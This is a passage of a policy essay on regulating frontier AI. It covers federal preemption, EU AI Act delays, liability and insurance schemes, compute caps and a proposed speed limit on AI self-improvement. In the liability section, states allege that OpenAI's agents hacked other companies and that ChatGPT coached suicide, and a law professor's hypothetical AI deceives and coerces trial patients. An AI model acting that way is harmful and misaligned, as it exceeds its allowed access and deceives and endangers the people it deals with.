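The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws for three years. The bill they introduced in July would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published an outline that would let stronger state laws survive. This was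 a setback for the industry, whose main demand was to override state laws, though the full text of the new version was not yet public.

Congress still has not passed a broad law on frontier AI. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hashim expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, perhaps with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He estimated on election night that Democrats would have 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto.

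### Trump and Europe

It is hard to predict whether Trump would support any such law. His administration spent the first half of 2026 seeking a "minimally burdensome" national standard, but in June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, and in September Trump signed the voluntary Accord with AI companies. Two weeks before signing it, he rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*. In early November, Reuters quoted him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

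Industry influence may explain part of this record, but so may rivalry with China, which would matter to a president even without lobbying. Hashim thinks the election defeat and companies' growing reluctance to upset a Democratic Congress could lead Trump to sign a law he would have refused a year earlier.

The European Union is a clearer example of Lindblom's mechanism. Its AI Act was due to apply strict rules to high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, in August 2026. In June, the European Parliament and the member states' governments approved a delay to 2 December 2027 for these uses (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*) and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Supporters spoke of reducing burdens and "protecting Europe's competitiveness" (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). They feared that strict rules would drive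 investment away. They also had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards that companies needed were late.

Raposo also criticises the delay, but she thinks the Act demands too much. She complains that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. Mills confirms that the obligations on risk management, data and human oversight did not change, and that since August companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. The EU's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since 2025, so the delay, though a real concession, affects employers and banks more than frontier AI.

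### Whether a pause would crash the markets

AI investment is now so large that a pause could hurt even people who don't use AI. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, former second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a fall in share prices as large as the dot-com crash would cost American households about $20 trillion. They would then spend less, and the economy would slow. A president who ordered a pause could be blamed for the losses and the slowdown, and would face intense pressure to lift the pause.

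The damage from a crash depends heavily on who has borrowed. Technology shares on the Nasdaq exchange lost almost 80% of their value between 2000 and 2002, but the American recession of 2001 was short and mild because shareholders bore most of the losses. The housing crash a few years later caused a far worse recession because banks and families had borrowed against the houses. AI companies are borrowing more, so a pause becomes more dangerous for the financial system the longer governments wait. The risk of a crash is therefore a reason to act early, although critics usually cite it as a reason not to act.

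Not every pause would cause a crash. Companies could keep selling existing models during a halt to training, and investors would react less to a limit that governments announced years ahead. Markets could also fall without any pause, if revenue stays below what data-centre owners need. A government might then rescue the companies. That would give it an unusual chance to impose conditions, but it might be too anxious to revive investment to impose any.

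The cost of a pause also has to be weighed against the risk it would reduce. A recession that cut a year's American output by 3% would cost roughly $1 trillion. If a catastrophe would do $50 trillion of damage, a pause that caused such a recession would break even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a serious recession would not by itself make a pause a bad choice. The difficulty is political, because people would see the recession but not the reduction in risk.

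Local politics may already be contradicting Lindblom's prediction. Data centres employ few people once they are built, and many voters blame them for higher electricity bills, so rejecting one can win votes. After the election, Hashim reports, Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If these moratoria happen and last, officials will have deterred a great deal of investment and stayed in office.

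### When business loses

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business power depends on how closely the public is watching. In a 2011 book, he compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about the subject, and managers usually got the rules they wanted, because politicians relied on their expertise and had no reason to defy them. Culpepper calls these conditions "quiet politics". Executive pay angered the public much more, and managers had less control over what governments did about it.

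Finance fits this pattern. Congress passed strict rules when voters were furious, then loosened them in technical bills that few people followed. AI has also fit the pattern so far. The industry lost the Senate vote and the ballot measures, which were public and easy to understand, but did better in Colorado's redrafting and New York's negotiations over the final text.

This suggests a trade-off that the futility argument leaves out. A pause is harder to pass than a licensing law because it costs the companies more, but voters can easily tell if a government lifts it. They will rarely notice if the government changes the definition of a reportable incident or lets companies choose their own evaluators, so a licensing law could remain in force long after it had stopped protecting anyone. Attention also fades, and most of the public anger in 2026 was about data centres, bills and jobs, not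 loss of control.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2014 book on preventing regulatory capture, think scholars are too quick to diagnose it. They ask for evidence that a policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately caused the move. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has reduced the public benefit of regulation but not eliminated it.

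Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% without a rule and would be 10% with a good one. If lobbying weakens the rule so that the risk is 15%, that is weak capture, and the rule is still well worth having. Tobacco regulation and post-2008 bank regulation both look like examples of this. The futility argument requires something close to strong capture. The clearest case would be an empty federal law that cancelled effective state laws and reassured the public, leaving the risk at, say, 22%. The wording on pre-emption matters so much because it determines whether a federal law would cancel those state laws.

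The book also describes defences. Daniel Schwarcz examines public advocates, such as a Texas office that represents policyholders before the state's insurance regulator, which ensure that officials don't hear only from companies. Nolan McCarty shows that complicated industries are hard to regulate because officials may have to learn about them from the companies themselves. This problem is severe in AI, partly because of pay. Most US civil-service salaries stop at about $200,000, half of what Anthropic advertises for some entry-level jobs. Government testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute help, but only if they can keep their staff.

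### Whether a pause would protect the leading companies

Libertarians make nearly the opposite charge, that large companies would welcome restrictions because they keep competitors out. Scholars at the Cato Institute have long argued that big business often supports regulation its smaller rivals cannot afford to comply with. Stigler's theory included this too, as he listed control over new entrants among the main favours an industry seeks from the state.

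An EconoTimes article, first published by The Conversation, argues that the slowdown Amodei proposed in September could serve AI companies' own interests. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could block smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A voluntary slowdown could also delay stricter laws, such as Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, and give companies time to recover what they have spent.

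The part about fixed costs is right. If complying with a rule cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take 0.03% of Anthropic's current annualized revenue and 40% of the revenue of a start-up that earned $50 million. Lawmakers can spare start-ups most of this burden by exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act and California's law do. But a start-up that wanted to overtake the leaders would eventually lose the exemption, and a pause would prevent it from overtaking them at all.

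Whether the leading companies want a pause is much less clear. Leading the Future, which says regulation entrenches incumbents, gets much of its money from the president of OpenAI, one of the main incumbents. Its other large donors are venture capitalists, who own stakes in many start-ups and so have better reason to fear barriers to entry. Meta and Nvidia also rejected a coordinated slowdown. A leading company might well welcome costly standards that it already meets, but it has much less to gain from a cap on capabilities.

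A rule can help an incumbent and still reduce harm. Philip Morris, which sold about half of America's cigarettes, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. Its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder to take customers from the leading brand. The share of adults who smoked then fell from about 21% to about 11% by 2023. The law was one of several causes, but protecting Philip Morris's market share evidently did not prevent the decline.

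Having fewer competitors might make AI development safer, as it usually does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the remaining companies would have more power, including more power to weaken future rules. A government that protected a few companies from competition would therefore have good reason to tax their extra profits and watch them more closely.

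## Which measures change incentives, and which only buy time?

Many measures lie between a bare pause and a new economic system, such as taxing the leading companies' extra profits. A measure changes incentives if it makes careful development more profitable than fast development, as the fine does in the two-firm example. A measure that only delays both firms buys time, but each will still prefer Fast when the delay ends. The table covers eight measures besides licensing and public ownership.

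| Measure | What it changes for a company | Who could escape | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | It pays for harm, up to what it owns | Companies with few assets, or none within a court's reach | Nine states are suing OpenAI |
| Compulsory insurance | It pays for risk now, before any accident | Foreign developers | No US requirement; a small voluntary market |
| Tax on compute or risk | Each calculation costs more | Companies that train abroad | Proposals only |
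| Cap on compute | The largest training runs become illegal | Companies with more efficient methods | Current thresholds mostly trigger duties, not limits |
| Data-centre moratorium | New capacity arrives later | Owners of existing data centres | Dozens of local bans |
| Speed limit on AI that builds AI | A new model cannot immediately help build the next | Companies that relabel their research | An outline for a law; a 14-day version at Anthropic |
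| Tax on exceptional profits | Winning is worth less | Companies that report losses | Proposals only |
| Competition law | It affects how many rivals there are and what they may agree | Companies with a government exemption | In force, and an obstacle to a joint slowdown |

### Suing for harm

Courts can make AI companies pay for harm without a new law. Victims ordinarily have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability the company pays no matter how careful it was.

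Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of releasing ChatGPT while knowing that it harmed users (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). The state wants damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT coaches people to kill themselves and that OpenAI's agents hacked other companies (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and is reviewing its misaligned models.

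Some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If a court agreed, a consumer-protection case would limit research in a way that Congress has not.

Such suits can change what companies do. In August, Meta settled claims from nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media for $18 billion and agreed to stronger safety measures. According to Fortune, Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, which makes sense for a company that can no longer choose to be Fast. Some chatbot companies had begun changing their practices by May, after Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI (Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026)).

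Legislators are considering opposite rules for larger harms. A model state bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would impose strict liability on frontier developers if a model caused at least 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. It also could not use contracts to pass the cost to its customers. In Illinois, OpenAI supported a bill that would protect developers from liability at almost the same thresholds, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

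### Harms larger than the company

Like the fine in the two-firm example, liability deters a company only up to the point of bankruptcy. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three safety programmes. Under strict liability, the costs work out as follows:

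| Programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Each cost includes the price of the programme. The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but the company chooses the basic one because it can lose only the $5 billion it has.

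Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. In this example, negligence helps only if courts do not demand too much care. If they accepted the advanced programme as reasonable, it would cost the company $50 million in total, and the company would choose it over the basic one. If they required the comprehensive programme, the company would save money by keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

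Liability can make a company more dangerous. A company that already expects a ruinous judgment has little more to lose, so it may develop AI faster in the hope of earning enough to survive. Liability also gives companies a reason not to investigate their own models, because a victim's lawyers can use what they find. Ramakrishnan argued in 2024 that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, was the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks independent inspectors urgently need legal power to check developers before harm occurs.

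### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, thinks courts could get round the limit of bankruptcy by charging companies for catastrophes that nearly happened. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial by deceiving and coercing them:

1. The drug injures 100 patients, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary compensation comes to $10 million.
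2. The jury decides that using such a deceptive system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.
3. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion.
4. The company pays the $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million to each patient, on top of the compensation.

The company can pay this bill, but nobody could collect $1 trillion from it after the catastrophe. Companies that expect such bills have a reason to reduce the risk of disasters they could never pay for.

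American courts would have to change their practice considerably. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to make these damages many times larger than the compensation. Here the punitive damages would be 200 times larger. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, and it would also let companies know the rule in advance. A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, but a regulator has to make a similar estimate with less evidence, because no system has failed yet.

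The amount in the example is right only if every such deployment leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten did, the damages would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect. If a dangerous system gave no warning, there would be nothing to sue over. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also acknowledges that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much about large ones.

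Liability also has gaps in who can be sued. Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability* that courts may be unable to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in the country, and that governments are often immune. A victim also could not sue a company for making its rivals hurry, so liability covers the harm done by a company's own model but not the danger the company adds by racing.

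### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance would make companies pay for risk before anything went wrong. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. A fair premium would be $100 million a year, and safety work that halved the risk would save the company $50 million a year. Weil wants the required coverage to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company that could not find an insurer or raise enough capital to insure itself could not release the model.

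The insurer would then have a financial reason to be more cautious than the developer, but only if it expects to pay claims. Weil and Arnold (2025) therefore warn that insurance without liability probably won't work.

The best-known precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private companies were unwilling to build nuclear power plants if one accident could ruin them. The Act limits their liability and requires them to insure up to the limit. Each plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all reactor owners contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion, including dismantling the plant.

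Weil thinks this is the wrong model for AI. Engineers know how to make reactors safe, so regulators can enforce good practice even if the public bears the largest losses. But nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, and a limit on liability would remove the company's reason to find out. The shared pool is more promising because if every frontier developer had to contribute after a rival's disaster, each would have a reason to care about the others' safety.

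AI insurance is voluntary for now. Start-ups are competing to price the risk, according to an Institute for Law & AI article by an employee of one of them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes insurers moving away from AI cover. Insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks, since all the world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, together had well under $1 trillion in capital in 2025.

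### Taxes and caps on compute

A tax on risk would charge companies for danger before any accident, but Weil thinks it would be hard to design. A government can tax carbon because every ton does about the same damage, whereas nobody can say how much danger a particular training run adds. A tax on compute would be easier to collect, but it would charge a hospital's image-reading software and a dangerous experiment at the same rate.

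If the AI industry's computing power doubles every six months, a tax that kept it 30% lower than it would otherwise be would delay any given level by only about three months. The revenue might do more good than the delay, for example by paying for safety research. But a government that came to depend on the money would have a reason to want the industry to grow.

A cap offers more certainty. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit on quantity is better than a tax when damage rises steeply with the amount of an activity and the cost of cutting back rises more gradually. This fits AI if there is a level of capability beyond which people could lose control, though officials would have to keep lowering the cap as methods improved. Legislators in California and the European Union use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, not to forbid larger training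 runs. The closest measure to a cap is the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China, which limits Chinese developers rather than American ones.

Data-centre moratoria restrict compute indirectly. Goldman Sachs thinks they could affect 45% of planned American growth in capacity. If the industry planned to double its capacity in a year and moratoria blocked that share of the growth, capacity would rise by 55%, a level it would otherwise have reached about four and a half months earlier. Companies would then have to choose between training new models and serving customers. Those that already owned data centres would gain, because scarce computing power commands a higher price.

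### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

The newest proposal would limit how quickly AI can speed up its own development. On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and limits on capability that rise only as safety improves. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, that testers could block internal training as well as releases, and that states could pass stricter laws.

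Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the shorter wait as a sign of investor pressure. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

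In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop, the waits would add up to 84 days. Even that overstates the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, 14 days of work with the old model would take about nine days with the new one, so each wait delays the company by only about five days. Over six generations, it would lose four weeks, or about six months if each wait were 90 days.

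One advantage of the limit is that it becomes stricter as self-improvement becomes more powerful. If a new model made research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait would delay research by 81 days instead of 30. The limit would also change incentives, because rivals would have three months to catch up before the leader could use its best model to pull further ahead. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, being first would often be worth much less.

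Companies could evade the law fairly easily without inspectors. Anthropic still lets its safety researchers use a new model during the wait, and some of what they learn could also make models more capable. A company could improve its models in steps too small to count as a significant advance. The law wouldn't cover foreign developers.

Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Six weeks is almost half of the best Chinese open-weight model's 93-day lag. Anthropic gave up more than OpenAI did with its pauses, and no accident forced it to. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't punish every delay.

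### Profit taxes and competition law

A tax on profits does little to slow a race. In the two-firm example, a 50% tax would leave a firm facing a Careful rival with 8 if it chose Fast and 5 if it chose Careful. Against a Fast rival, it would keep 3 if it chose Fast and 1 if it chose Careful, so Fast is still better in both cases. Even if the government took everything above 10, a firm facing a Fast rival would still choose Fast, because it would keep 6 instead of 2.

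But the tax would weaken the firms politically, because it would halve the most that each would spend on lobbying for an exemption, from 6 to 3. A high rate has a precedent, since the United States taxed exceptional profits at up to 95% during the Second World War. A tax now would fall mainly on companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, because Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter.

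Competition law could make the race worse or help stop it. Breaking up a leading developer would reduce its power but add a competitor, which usually increases the danger in the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. A breakup would also be slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025, when he refused to break up the company.

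Antitrust law also discourages rivals from agreeing to slow down. Weil suggests that exemptions may be justified to ease a race between them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 may already offer a legal route, because it lets the president approve voluntary agreements that give companies a defence against antitrust suits. The government used it during the Covid pandemic so that companies could coordinate medical supplies. An exemption would cost taxpayers almost nothing, but officials would have to make sure that the companies agreed only on safety and not on prices.

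### Reforms that shift power

In *Strategy for Labor* (published in French in 1964), the philosopher André Gorz offered a different way to judge reforms. A "reformist" reform accepts the limits of what the existing system can accommodate and helps it run more smoothly. A "non-reformist" reform starts from what people need and gives them power they can use to win further changes. The same demand can be either. A programme to build 500,000 homes a year would be reformist if it subsidised private builders, but non-reformist if it took over land and made housing a public service.

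Price-Anderson is a clear example of a reform that stabilises a system, because it solved a problem for investors and left them in charge. Liability, insurance and compute taxes would mostly do the same for AI, since owners would pay for more of the risk they create but would still decide what to build. An antitrust exemption could even strengthen the leading companies if they set the pace of development among themselves.

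Inspectors who could block training would shift power, because companies would lose the final say over their own research. A compute cap that only a public body could raise would also shift power. Data-centre moratoria could shift power or only buy time. They give residents a new veto, but residents might trade it for lower electricity bills and never use it again. Profit taxes shift some power by taking money that companies could spend on politics.

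The effect of a pause alone also depends on who controls it. OpenAI decided when its pauses began and ended, so the pauses took no power from the company. A pause that only a legislature could lift would give elected politicians a new power over AI research.

Gorz's distinction does not rank measures by how much they reduce danger. A speed limit could reduce the risk of losing control of AI while leaving every company in private hands, and a profit tax could weaken the companies without slowing them down. Someone who mainly fears extinction and someone who mainly fears concentrated wealth could therefore rank these measures in opposite orders even if they agreed on the facts.

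### Which reform should come first

Supporters' first argument for pausing is that it would buy time for slower work. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that developers should stop making more powerful systems while today's still cannot or will not do things like disable a regional power grid. *Should we pace AI self-improvement* mentions that the time could also be used to improve security around biological laboratories. Häggström wants companies to stop even if their rivals do not, partly to alert the public.

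A pause could also give governments leverage. Companies that need permission to resume might accept insurance requirements, inspectors or higher taxes that they would otherwise fight for years. This works only if the pause has no fixed end date, because companies could wait out a fixed one.

Schneier and Sanders think pauses and moratoria don't address the main problem, and they also want companies to have a legal duty to people other than their majority shareholders. A critic could add that a pause would use up campaigners' limited money and attention on a measure that companies might reverse. Winning a pause could do almost as much damage as failing to win one if supporters stopped campaigning once the immediate danger seemed to have passed.

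Whether one reform uses up support for the next depends on what institutions it leaves behind. In Britain, the Factory Act of 1833 limited children's working hours in textile mills and created inspectors to enforce the limits. The inspectors' reports exposed abuses and became evidence for stricter laws, and in 1847 Parliament limited women and teenagers to ten hours of work a day. Karl Marx, who wanted to replace capitalism, later praised the ten-hour law as a victory of principle. An AI pause could likewise help later reformers if it created a permanent inspectorate, but a voluntary halt that left no institution would do little for them.

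The measures also take very different amounts of time. Amodei's waiting period could begin with the next model, whereas the Google case took almost five years to reach a decision on remedies. Some rules can also start in one country. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's long-term plan puts international coordination first. Critics who want new tax laws, corporate duties or antitrust remedies before any restriction on AI have to explain what would limit the danger while Congress and the courts considered those reforms.
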